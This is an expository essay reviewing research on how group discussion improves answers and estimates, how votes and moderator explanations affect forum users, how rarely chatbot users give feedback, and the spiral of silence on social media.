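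Trouche and colleagues then put students in Neuchâtel into groups of three to five. Alone, 22% of the students solved the Paul and Linda puzzle, and after discussion 63% gave the right answer. All 11 groups with a member who had already solved it adopted that person's answer, even though someone else was the most confident member in four of them. This count leaves out one group that had a solver but decided on "cannot be determined". Its members understood the logic but argued that widowers and people in civil unions might not count as either married or unmarried. Of the 11 groups that started without the right answer, only three found it, so discussion can produce a right answer as well as spread one.

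Confidence mattered more in one problem given to ten-year-olds. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, but many children answer €10 because buying the stamp back at a higher price looks like a loss. The right answer won in only 8 of the 13 groups where a child had found it, compared with 14 of 15 for two other problems. In four groups, the children with the right answer were on average less confident than those with a wrong one, and only one of these groups got it right. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a child could add up the transactions correctly and still be unable to explain what was wrong with €10. If so, someone who can justify the correct answer may also need to explain the other side's mistake to persuade them.

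### Demonstrable and judgemental questions

Psychologists call these puzzles intellective tasks, which have an answer that people can demonstrate within a shared system such as arithmetic or logic. Judgemental tasks, such as deciding how appealing a picture is or how severe a punishment should be, are at the other end of the scale and have no answer that can be proved this way. Many questions fall in between, such as the number of goals in a past World Cup, which has a correct value, but people without a reference book can only argue about what is plausible.

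Trouche and colleagues quote conditions for demonstrability that the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out in 1986. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member who has solved it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution. A question can therefore be demonstrable for one group and not for another. Groups of 13-year-olds who had not learned the necessary concepts failed to solve physics problems about speed, and discussion made their answers worse. For general-knowledge questions, earlier research found that weighting members' first answers by their confidence was enough to reproduce the group's decision.

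Feedback on forums and chatbots involves both kinds of question. In the Euro 2024 pair from Nvidia's guidelines, anyone with the match record can demonstrate that Spain won. Whether naming the right team matters more than getting the date and city right is a judgement, though most people would agree on it. An argument can settle who won for a reader who can check it, but it can only explain what the rater valued when the question is which detail matters more.

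Mercier and Claidière tried to cover the whole range at a science festival in 11 French towns. Their 1,958 participants, in 33 groups averaging nearly 60 people, thought about a problem alone for five minutes and then discussed it with their neighbours for ten. Each group received one problem. Thirteen groups had a logical or mathematical one, either the Paul and Linda puzzle or a version of the bat and ball with a baguette and a sweet. Two of these 13 groups had a correct majority before discussion, and all 13 did afterwards. The share of right answers rose from 12% to 84% for Paul and Linda and from 41% to 91% for the baguette problem. Unlike in the Lyon experiment, no groups saw answers without talking, so the study cannot separate the effect of arguments from that of extra time and social contact. It mainly extends the earlier result to much larger and more varied groups.

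The ethical problems were far less informative. Participants had to say how much money someone should receive after losing a little finger at work, or after finding that they had been eating earthworms in a restaurant meal. Some proposed a sum, some a monthly allowance and some the price of the meal, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of the answers because they fitted no category. Because the problems had no correct answer, the researchers could measure only whether people moved away from the most common response. They had included these problems as a control, expecting no systematic change, and on the advice of reviewers they put the results in a supplement and drew no strong conclusion. The experiment does not establish whether arguments improve ethical judgements, or what would count as an improvement.

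### Estimates

Numerical estimates are a harder test of whether arguments help, because sharing answers alone also improves accuracy. If one person guesses too high and another too low, their average is closer to the truth than a typical guess, even if neither gives a reason. Julia Minson, a psychologist who studies pairs, made this point in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, writing that two people who only exchange numbers until they agree are still more accurate than individuals.

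Mercier and Claidière, however, cite *Two to Tango* (Minson, Liberman and Ross, 2011) among the studies in which discussion improved accuracy much more than seeing another person's estimate did. Minson and colleagues also found that people who asked their partner what an estimate was based on moved further toward that estimate, and improved their accuracy more, than people who explained their own. Asking may work better because it makes people attend to somebody else's reasons instead of rehearsing their own. People tend to give a partner's estimate too little weight, and Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2012) found in *Naïve realism and capturing the “wisdom of dyads”* that they discount it more when the two disagree about a social or political issue.

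Discussion can also make answers worse, especially if it starts too early. In a reply to critics of their 2012 study, Minson and Mueller report that pairs who talked without first writing down separate estimates gave joint answers that were off by 40.4 percentage points on average. Averaging the estimates of two people who had worked independently gave an error of 34.4 points. In all the group experiments described above, people committed to an answer before they talked, so the gains from discussion may depend partly on that first silent vote.

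*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment, in which an audience of 5,180 at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, they answered all eight again alone. The main analysis used the 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete answer sheets.

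The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first guesses. More guesses could not close this gap, because averaging does not remove an error that most people share. The four groups also used less of people's time, about 27 minutes per question including their first guesses, compared with almost eight hours for the 1,400 first guesses. This weakens the argument that answers without reasons are worth collecting because they take little time, at least for questions on which most people share an error.

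A second chance to think does not explain the improvement. On the four questions that nobody discussed, averaging people's second answers reduced the error by less than 3%. But the groups exchanged both numbers and reasons, and Navajas and colleagues had no groups that could exchange only one. Instead, they tested seven formulas for combining the first guesses, such as taking the median or trusting the most confident member, and none did as well as the groups. When they repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 students, they also asked how the students had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" received the highest rating, an average of 7.7 out of 10. The ratings are weaker evidence than the formula comparison, since people may like to think that they reasoned together.

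### What the groups said to each other

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026, first posted in 2025), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, moved the task to online chatrooms, where they could read the discussions. In their first study, 500 people in groups of four estimated similar quantities, and the groups' answers had about 40% less error than the average of their members' first guesses. Ten raters then scored each chat on how much people shared and combined their first guesses. They also scored how much people broke the problem into parts, roughly estimated each part and calculated a new answer, a method named after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

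Groups that broke the problem down tended to make smaller errors (correlation −0.20), and groups that traded numbers tended to make larger ones (0.16). Both correlations were weak, and the first accounts for only about 4% of the variation in error. The two kinds of group had been equally accurate before they talked, and groups that chatted longer were not reliably more accurate, so neither ability nor time spent explains the difference.

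Two sample chats in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' preprint show how much the methods can overlap. Both groups had to estimate the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk, which has 206. The first group compared guesses of 75, 100, 300 and 400 and settled on 250. The second likened the Obelisk to a building of about 20 floors. One member suggested 10 steps per floor, which gives an almost perfect estimate of 200, but another corrected this to 15, which gives 300. Someone then felt that 300 was too many, and this group also settled on 250.

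To test for cause and effect, the researchers showed 60 new groups one of two short videos. Half learned to break problems down, and the other half learned to share their estimates and combine them however they liked. The groups that learned to break problems down made smaller errors, but the evidence is not strong. The main test only just reached significance (p = 0.039), and the confidence interval for the standardised effect size ran from −0.09 to 0.61, which includes zero. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, praises the research overall but points out that 30 groups per condition are too few for a well-powered study. All the groups could also chat freely, so the experiment compares two ways of talking and provides little evidence about silent votes.

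A third study compared 20 groups using the method together with 80 people using it alone. Those who had worked in groups made smaller errors in their final individual answers. Remarks such as "too much" or "too little" were more common in the groups, and people whose chats contained more of them tended to do better afterwards. Reasons may help even when nobody can demonstrate the answer, because a rough calculation shows the assumptions behind it. Another person can object to 15 steps per floor without knowing the total, whereas a bare estimate of 300 gives them only the final number to correct.

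### Lost independence

Discussion makes people's answers more alike, which can cancel some of its benefits. Mercier and Claidière saw this in their two factual problems. Nearly everybody had guessed too low for the number of lifts in the Empire State Building, and discussion raised the guesses and brought each group's average closer to the truth. After groups discussed the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup, the typical person's error fell from 96 to 52, but the group averages did not consistently improve.

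Suppose two people had guessed 45 and 245 goals, when the correct number was 145. Each would be wrong by 100, but their average would be right. If they then talked and moved to 95 and 195, each error would halve and the average would stay the same. Discussion can therefore help readers on a forum, who learn from each other, but add little for a researcher who will average the answers anyway.

In the Buenos Aires audience, revised answers moved closer together within each group, while the groups' averages moved further apart. Navajas and colleagues used this by averaging answers from different groups, which gave 26% less error than averaging the same number of answers from the same groups. Their results support holding many small discussions, with no group able to hear the others. A public comment thread is more like one large discussion, and on most forums the visible score also influences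 later voters.

Theory also supports discussion before a vote, with exceptions. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2025) models voters who hold different pieces of evidence and may share them. Without discussion, a majority vote counts a widely known fact once for every person who knows it and gives too little weight to strong evidence that only a few people have. Sharing evidence usually reduces these errors. But in four kinds of case in the model, discussion makes the majority less reliable, always because it worsens the overcounting of widespread evidence. This could happen, for instance, if a discussion spreads one familiar argument to everybody while the few people with rarer evidence keep it to themselves.

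## Studies of votes and explanations on live forums

Most authors on a live forum receive votes but little discussion. The forum records both the votes and what each author writes next, so researchers can check whether people learn anything from votes alone.

### What authors do after a downvote

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied reader comments on four news sites: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN, and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. Disqus, which ran the comment sections, supplied a complete record from March 2012 to August 2013, with 42 million comments and about 140 million votes.

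To define a bad reception, the researchers asked 66 people how they would feel about receiving various combinations of upvotes and downvotes. The share of upvotes predicted the answers much better than the number of upvotes. The researchers therefore called a comment negatively evaluated if its share of upvotes fell in the bottom quarter for its site, and positively evaluated if it fell in the top quarter, counting only comments with at least ten votes. This accounts for voting habits on each site, but it means that a comment with mostly upvotes could count as negatively evaluated. The bottom quarter ended at 73% upvotes on CNN and at 96% on Breitbart, where a comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as negatively evaluated.

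People who write bad comments get more downvotes and may go on writing bad comments, so simply comparing upvoted and downvoted authors would be misleading. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its words alone, and used the prediction to measure the quality of the text. They then paired authors whose comments had almost the same predicted quality, but where one had been received well and the other badly. Paired authors also wrote at similar length, had posted about as often, and had received a similar share of upvotes in the past. On CNN this produced 35,640 pairs. The researchers then compared each author's next three comments.

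Downvoted authors' writing got worse, while upvoted authors showed no consistent change. Downvoted authors also posted 30% more often than before, compared with 20% more for upvoted authors and 15% less for authors who received no votes. Authors gave other people more downvotes in the week after a bad reception than in the week before. Readers also seemed to hold a bad comment against its author. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than predicted from their wording, although a better model of text quality might shrink that gap.

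One objection is that flame wars (long hostile arguments between commenters) would produce the same pattern even if downvotes had no effect. Suppose someone in a quarrel posts an insult that the text model doesn't detect. Readers downvote it, and the quarrel continues. The record then shows a downvote followed by more comments of lower quality.

Cheng and colleagues replied that flame wars usually stay within one thread, whereas text quality declined about as much when authors moved to another thread. They also found that the people voting on an author changed drastically from one comment to the next, so the same enemies were not following authors around. These findings answer the narrow version of the objection well, but someone furious about an election can carry the anger from thread to thread and annoy new people in each.

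The text model is too weak to rule this out. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.22 with the actual shares of upvotes, so they accounted for about 5% of the variation. When voters rejected one of two comments that the model considered equal, they may have noticed a real difference. Ratings of the paired comments by people who could not see the votes could show whether they had. The researchers asked people to rate 171 comments, but used the ratings to validate the model, not to check the pairs.

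### Different sites and different measures

In a newer study in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, Deolankar, Fong and Sriram also found that downvoted people post more, but they describe what those people write more favorably. *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they followed 17,525 users of Reddit, a site made up of thousands of communities called subreddits, for 61 days and collected nearly two million comments.

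The study compared users whose karma losses were equal but not equally noticeable, instead of matching authors by their text. People pay most attention to the first digit of a number, so a fall in karma from 101 to 99 looks worse than a fall from 102 to 100, though both are losses of two points. Which side of a round number a user is on should be mostly luck, so comparing the two groups shows what happens when people notice a loss. The users with the more noticeable loss were more likely to post again, and they tended to keep posting more until their karma had recovered. They stayed in the communities that had downvoted them and also tried new ones.

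To measure tone, the researchers used software that rates how emotionally intense a text is about each topic. When an intensely worded comment's vote score fell from positive to negative, its author tended to use milder language the next time they discussed the topic. The researchers compared these comments with others by the same users whose scores fell without changing sign, according to *Tuning the tension*, a University of Michigan press release about an earlier version of the study. They found no equivalent effect of positive feedback.

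This result covers only people who mentioned the topic again, so it would miss anyone who stopped discussing it because of the downvotes. Milder comments are also not necessarily better. Someone who has learned not to call an opponent insane may still be making the same false claim, and in that case they have not understood a downvoter who objected to the claim.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used to deduct reputation points from users who downvoted a question. *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) uses the removal of this penalty to study downvotes, because it made downvoting easier for reasons unrelated to the quality of any particular question. Downvotes made people less likely to ask or answer again, but those who did wrote longer questions and answers. Yang interprets the extra length as an effort to improve, but longer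 questions are not always clearer, and careless users may have left while careful ones stayed.

Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?*, studied the effects of upvotes using 11 million Reddit posts from 2020. They compared users who wrote posts scoring in the top quarter for their subreddit with users who wrote posts scoring in the bottom half, matching them on earlier scores, posting rate, removals, account age and common phrases in their posts. Over the next two weeks, the highly upvoted users' posts scored an estimated 57% higher than they would otherwise have done. These users also posted 2% more per day and had about 3% fewer posts removed per day. New users showed the largest changes in posting and removals. All the effects, including the 57%, were small compared with the ordinary variation between users.

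| Study | Comparison | Later quantity | Later content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, news sites | Lowest and highest quarters by share of upvotes | More after both, most after downvotes | Worse text after downvotes, no clear change after upvotes |
| Deolankar and colleagues, Reddit | More and less noticeable losses of karma; scores that did and did not turn negative | More | Milder tone |
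| Yang, Stack Overflow | Questions with and without downvotes | Less | Longer |
| Lambert and colleagues, Reddit | Top quarter and bottom half by score | Slightly more after upvotes | Higher scores, slightly fewer removals |

Much of the disagreement about content arises because the studies measure different things. The same downvoted author could write more, sound calmer, and still use words that news readers tend to dislike, and none of the four measures shows whether an argument improved. The findings on quantity conflict more directly, and a plausible explanation is that people come to these sites for different reasons. A programmer who asks a question wants an answer and can look for it elsewhere, while someone commenting on the news often wants to argue, and a Reddit user has a public score to repair.

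Site design may also matter. A commenter on *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, a LessWrong discussion of the news-site study, suspected that the results depend on whether a site keeps downvoted comments as visible as upvoted ones. An author whose comment stays in full view still has an audience to argue with, but continuing is less rewarding if a few downvotes hide the comment.

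The findings about upvotes also differ partly because a comment's score can rise when its share of upvotes cannot. On all four news sites, at least a quarter of comments with ten or more votes had no downvotes, so their share was already 100%. If an author's typical comment goes from 10 upvotes to 16 with no downvotes, its score rises by 60% but its share stays the same. A second reason is that Lambert and colleagues drew their control group from the bottom half of posts, so some of the 57% may be harm from a poor reception rather than benefit from a good one. They also compared posts that received gold, a paid award that Reddit has since discontinued, with posts of any score that received none. The estimated gain in later scores was smaller, at 19%.

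Several studies suggest that getting no feedback discourages users more than getting negative feedback. On the news sites, the authors most likely to leave had received no feedback. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, found that negative feedback on a restaurant review platform made users more likely to stay than no feedback. *Any feedback is welcome*, also about a review platform, reports that it improved the quality and frequency of reviews. An author who gets even an unexplained downvote knows that somebody read the piece. However, posts without votes are often in places with few readers, so people may leave because of the small audience rather than the lack of votes.

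### How one vote changes the next

A score can also be hard to learn from because later voters see it. In 2013 Muchnik, Aral and Taylor published a randomized experiment on this, which Taylor (2013) summarises in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. They worked for five months with a news site where people could vote on comments. MIT News reports that they could not name the site for legal reasons, but that it resembled Reddit.

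The researchers planted a first vote on some new comments. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got an upvote, 1,942 got a downvote, and 95,290 got neither. Because the comments were assigned to these groups at random, the three groups should have been equally good on average, and any later difference between them came from the planted vote.

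*Meta*, a LessWrong post about what the experiment means for that site's karma, quotes the main results. The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it. If 50 in 1,000 first viewers would normally upvote a comment, about 66 would do so with the planted upvote. Readers did not correct the false upvote by downvoting more, and by the end of the study these comments' scores were on average 25% higher than those of the control group.

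Planted downvotes had no lasting effect on the average score. Taylor explains that some readers followed the downvote and others voted against it, and the two reactions cancelled out. The readers who voted against it behaved like the EA Forum users who upvote posts with negative scores to bring them back towards neutral. On a site like this, undeserved upvotes affect scores for longer than undeserved downvotes do.

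The researchers tested whether planted votes changed people's opinions or only attracted people who upvote everything. They followed the same users over time and compared how they voted under each condition. They found little sign that the planted votes attracted a different kind of voter. The proportion of upvotes did change within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

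The effect appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but the researchers could not detect it in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" section. The site did not sort comments by score, so the planted upvote did not move a comment up the page. The effect could be larger on the many forums that do sort by score.

Results from Reddit fit this idea. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports an experiment in which randomly assigned downvotes did lower final scores. Reddit can rank posts and comments by score, so an early downvote may push a post so far down that few people see it and can offset the vote. Lambert and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers inflated the upvotes on Reddit posts. Those posts then attracted more upvotes and replies in both political and non-political subreddits.

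If votes were independent, a planted upvote would add one point and have no further effect. The jury theorem assumes this independence. In the earlier example, the majority of 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time is right 98% of the time. If each voter after the first has a 20% chance of copying the first vote, that falls to about 72%. Adding more voters lowers it further, toward 60%, because the majority of a very large crowd will agree with the first voter.

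The 20% is invented for the example, and the experiment did not measure copying in this form. A large enough crowd would overcome a bad start as long as later voters copied less than one time in six. But a forum reader who sees 60 points cannot tell how many of them are independent opinions. Hiding the total until a reader has voted would make the votes more independent, but people could no longer use the total to decide what to read.

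### Explanations for removed posts

Moderators who remove a post often have to explain why, while voters seldom do. Moderators' explanations differ somewhat from a voter's reasons because they usually cite a rule, come from someone with authority, and accompany a penalty. But they let researchers study what happens when many people are told what was wrong with their posts.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied explanations for post removals in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. The explanations often taught users about the community's norms, and users who received one had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for large forums because a bot can explain thousands of removals a day. *Transparency in moderation really matters*, a post on the support forum of the discussion software Discourse,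 quotes the study's abstract.

The study is observational, and moderators choose which removals to explain. They may explain a removal to a newcomer who forgot to tag a post but not to a spammer, and the newcomer would probably have broken fewer rules afterwards even without an explanation. Regression can adjust for recorded differences, such as how much a user had posted before, but not for unrecorded signs of good faith that a moderator noticed. The subreddits that explain their removals may also have clearer rules or more patient moderators.

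A study from the University of Florida's Warrington College of Business compared post removals with and without explanations for about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke fewer rules and their posts earned more upvotes, and both changes were larger when the removal came with an explanation. This suggests people can learn something even from an unexplained removal. A removal is less ambiguous than a downvote because it normally means the post broke a rule, and users can usually see the rules.

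In some communities, the effect of giving a reason is hard to isolate. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) is about ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Moderators there usually reply to a removed comment with the reason and instructions for an appeal. A third removal within six months leads to a temporary ban. If someone behaves better after a removal, the cause might be the reason, the chance to appeal, or the threat of a ban.

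Explanations may also affect how people feel about a removal. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a post of theirs was removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. People who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. But a survey like this cannot show whether the explanation changed their views, because someone who already suspects that a post broke the rules may be more willing to read the explanation and accept it.

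A public explanation of why a post was removed may also help people other than the post's author. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) used 85.5 million posts from two large subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/science. The researchers matched users who saw a removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who saw none. The bystanders later posted more and interacted more with others. However, Lambert and colleagues report that seeing the explanations did not teach bystanders the community's norms. An explanation may reassure onlookers that moderators are active without teaching them the rule, perhaps because they have no mistake of their own to connect it with.

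Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, asked whether it matters who gives the explanation and how. They collected 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025 in which the moderator's message named the user. They sorted the messages by the type of account that sent them: a bot, a moderator's personal account, or a shared "modteam" account that does not show which moderator acted.

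They then estimated how each user reacted. Users counted as probably self-censoring if they posted less than about 16% as much as before, and as probably resistant if moderators removed an unusually large share of their later posts. All other users counted as compliant. By these measures, bots produced the most compliance and the least self-censorship, and shared team accounts produced the most self-censorship.

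One possible reason is that people take a bot's message less personally. Another is that bots mostly handle simple problems, such as a badly formatted title, which are easy to fix and unlikely to embarrass anyone. Zhou and colleagues examined the type of violation, but two removals for "formatting" can still differ greatly. The measure of compliance is also broad, since it includes anyone who keeps posting and stays out of trouble, whether or not they understood the message.

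The effect of an explanation's wording depended on the violation. For routine violations, longer explanations and messages that addressed the user directly were associated with less resistance. For serious violations, these features could backfire, while emphatic messages and appeals to the good of the community did better. Only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context that the researchers tested remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so wording seems to matter in particular situations rather than in general.

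These studies moderately support the view that people break fewer rules after learning which rule they broke. It is less clear that explained downvotes would help in the same way. An author can check whether a title lacked a tag, just as the students in the group experiments could check the price of the ball. An author who is told "This argument is unconvincing" has much less to check, and no particular reason to obey the reader who said it.

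### Replacing the downvote or labelling it

*Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting*, an anonymous and unpublished draft, tested whether removing the downvote leads people to write down their objections instead, as a forum that wants reasons might hope. The study used Reddit, where moderators could hide the button by changing their subreddit's design. Contrary to that hope, subreddits with a hidden button had about 2% fewer comments per post than subreddits on related topics. In 21 subreddits that hid the button during the study, comments per post fell by 24%. The draft's text once calls this change an increase, but its table and conclusion both give a decrease.

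The draft suggests two explanations. Readers may be less interested in discussing a post that does not look controversial, and downvoting may lead some people to go on to write a comment. Hiding the button is a crude test, though, because users can turn off a subreddit's design. One commenter in *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*, a thread on the discussion site Tildes about a similar trial, estimated that the change had reached fewer than 40% of voters, mostly because so many people used phones. The moderators who ran that trial also said they had too little data for a reliable conclusion.

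A restaurant review platform went further and disabled downvotes. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, found that users then wrote fewer but better reviews. The drop in quantity fits the evidence that even negative feedback keeps people involved. The gain in quality is harder to reconcile with *Any feedback is welcome*, in which negative feedback improved reviews. Yu and colleagues note that people often misuse downvotes to target others. Perhaps a fair downvote helps the reviewer who receives it, but the prospect of unfair ones discourages careful reviewers.

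Another proposal, from a user in the Tildes thread, was to keep the downvote but require a comment with it. Someone replied that many people would just type "downvote." The objection seems right, because a site can force people to write something but not to give a reason. The developer of Tildes pointed to a compromise, a set of tags that readers could attach to comments, though he had switched it off at the time to make changes.

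Slashdot, a technology news site, built the same idea into its votes long ago. A moderator who raises or lowers a comment by a point also picks a label, such as "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" or "Flamebait". Readers can give the labels different weights, so someone tired of jokes can push funny comments down. The menu also includes "Overrated" and "Underrated", which in effect let a moderator vote without giving a reason. Lambert and colleagues cite research showing that Slashdot's moderation can pick out good and bad comments, along with some of the difficulties. That research supports the system as a whole but doesn't show that the labels improved on plain votes.

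LessWrong lets readers vote separately on a comment's overall quality and on whether they agree with it, two questions that a single vote mixes together. A comment with 20 points for quality and −15 for agreement was apparently worth reading but, in most voters' opinion, wrong. With a single vote, the same comment might have ended near zero and looked as if it had drawn no interest. The second vote takes one more click and reveals some of the context behind the first.

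Separate votes for quality and agreement help only if readers use them differently. A reader who is annoyed by a claim may press both down arrows, and readers can follow earlier votes on each scale just as they do on a single one. An author who has lost points for quality also cannot learn from the agreement vote whether the comment was rude, unclear or off topic. LessWrong's reacts can provide that information if a reader chooses one.

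Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, collects reasons more systematically. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, then tick reasons from a list. The reasons for rating a note unhelpful include missing or unreliable sources and biased language. If unusually many raters tick the same fault, the note needs a higher helpfulness score before X will show it to the public.

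Ticked reasons are easy to count, and they suit common faults, such as a missing source. They are less useful for unusual ones. A rater who knows that a note's source is reliable but three years out of date can tick "incorrect information", but its author will not learn from the tick that a newer figure exists.

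## Records of disagreement that stays silent

Reasons ticked from a list, as on Community Notes, come only from people who choose to rate. Disagreement can go unheard when a person gives no feedback, votes without saying why, or gives a full judgement that is lost when researchers average it with others.

### Readers and users who give no feedback

A forum's public record holds votes and comments, but nothing from readers who leave neither. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) cites research showing that a small fraction of users writes the content on social media, and that most members of online communities are lurkers, who read without posting. Lurkers may not disagree with anything. Some only want to learn about a topic, and others see that somebody has already posted their opinion.

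Companies that run chatbots can measure more precisely how often users stay silent, because they log the conversations. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used inside Google. The 372 developers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 replies, or 0.6%. Written feedback is also rare. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which fewer than 4% contained any, and some of it was as vague as "wrong".

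People give far more feedback when somebody asks for it. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), the researchers asked participants to report on each analysis they completed with an AI agent, and received 96 reports for 111 conversations. Interface design also matters. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and grouped the obstacles to good feedback into four categories: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. They then built an interface meant to reduce these obstacles, and 20 testers gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ChatGPT. Both studies probably overstate the feedback ordinary users would give, since participants know that researchers will read it.

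The few users who give feedback without being asked are unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, warns that such data may over-represent both very good and very bad exchanges. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that users respond far more often when something has gone wrong. It cites a deployed system whose quality was estimated at 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction.

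A modest difference in clicking habits could produce a gap that large. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 8,300 are good. If users rate 1% of the good answers and 9.5% of the bad ones, the company receives 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, so only 34% of the ratings are positive. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way would not correct this figure.

The choice of button also affects which opinions a company learns about. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose users could send a "Love" reaction. The researchers found these reactions useful as a sign of satisfaction, but warned that a reward model trained only on them would mainly capture positive tone. A user who found an answer correct but dull would probably not have sent a "Love" reaction.

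A missing rating is hard to interpret. A developer who never rates the coding assistant may be satisfied, may not care enough to interrupt the work, or may have stopped using it. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages sounded more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and people stop using tools for many reasons, but it fits the idea that some users show their dissatisfaction by leaving.

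### The spiral of silence

In 1974 the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who believe their opinion is in the minority keep quiet to avoid social isolation. Their silence makes the opinion look rarer than it is, which discourages others who hold it from speaking. She called this the spiral of silence.

*The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a small correlation, 0.10, between how much support people perceived for their political opinions and whether they expressed them. In a group where half the people think the others agree with them and half the people speak up, that would mean 55% of those who expect agreement speak up, compared with 45% of the rest. The effect was no weaker online than offline. It was largest, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that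 affected their own lives. In the same hypothetical group, that would mean 67% compared with 33%.

The average may hide differences between sites. *Platform affordances and spiral of silence* (Oz, Shahin and Greeves, 2024) surveyed a representative sample of Americans about discussing systemic racism online. Fear of isolation significantly affected whether people expressed their opinions on Facebook, but not on Twitter. The difference is consistent with the larger effect among family and friends, because Facebook users are more often connected to people they know offline.

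Zhao and colleagues tested the theory on Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms. Scraping posts would have missed the opinions that people withhold, so the researchers used a language model to generate controversial topics, such as affirmative action and military spending, and asked community members to check that the topics belonged in their communities. They then asked members of political subreddits to imagine a relevant post on which nobody had yet expressed their view, and to say whether they would post that view from their main account and whether they would upvote it if somebody else posted it. The analysis covered 439 responses from 58 people.

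Participants said they would probably post 27.9% of the opinions they thought were in the minority and 52.8% of those they thought were in the majority. The paper also gives 47.2% for the majority, but only 52.8% fits its results on upvoting. Upvotes would reveal many of the opinions that participants would not post. The table combines the two sets of answers.

| What participants would probably do | Minority opinions | Majority opinions |
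|---|---|---|
| Post the opinion | 28% | 53% |
| Not post it, but upvote it | 38% | 31% |
| Neither | 34% | 16% |

About a third of minority opinions would leave no trace, twice the share for majority opinions. Even this is optimistic, because nobody can upvote an opinion until somebody has posted it. If everyone who holds a view waits for someone else to post first, the forum's record will look the same as if nobody held it.

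A small group of paid survey participants predicted their own behaviour, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The gap is also larger than the meta-analysis would suggest, perhaps because the researchers chose topics likely to provoke disagreement. They found some signs that communities can influence the gap. Participants were more willing to post minority opinions in subreddits they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed a larger share of posts, but a survey cannot show that either feature was the cause.

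The researchers also compared the political leanings of r/politics members with those of the sources linked there. About 74% of the political links came from liberal-leaning sources, while 59% of active members described themselves as liberal. Conservative members may be keeping quiet, but a few prolific liberal posters could also produce this gap. So could the subreddit's rule allowing links only from approved news sources, which may lean further left than its members do.

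Fear of disapproval can push ratings up as well. *Silence in the crowd* studied an online review system and concluded that fear of isolation made members less willing to post neutral and negative reviews, so the visible opinions were too positive. Private chatbot feedback may have the opposite bias, because other users don't see who clicked thumbs-down. If so, a company can't correct its ratings by assuming that silent people are always happier or always less happy than those who respond.

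### Votes without explanations

People who downvote without commenting have explained why in discussions on the EA Forum and LessWrong. They most often cite lack of time. One EA Forum reader said that time was the main obstacle and social considerations only an occasional one, which suggests that anonymous commenting would remove only the smaller obstacle. For others, social considerations matter more. The reader who explained an objection to the post that fell from 8 points to 4 said that doing so might mean bearing more of the burden of the conflict than the silent voters did.

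Some voters are not trying to help the author. One LessWrong user described opening posts already at −20 and adding a strong downvote when the argument was too confused to answer. Another said that voting serves other readers, who need bad posts filtered out whether or not the author learns anything. These explanations come from people willing to discuss their votes in public. Someone who downvotes out of spite is less likely to say so, and the threads can't show how common such votes are.

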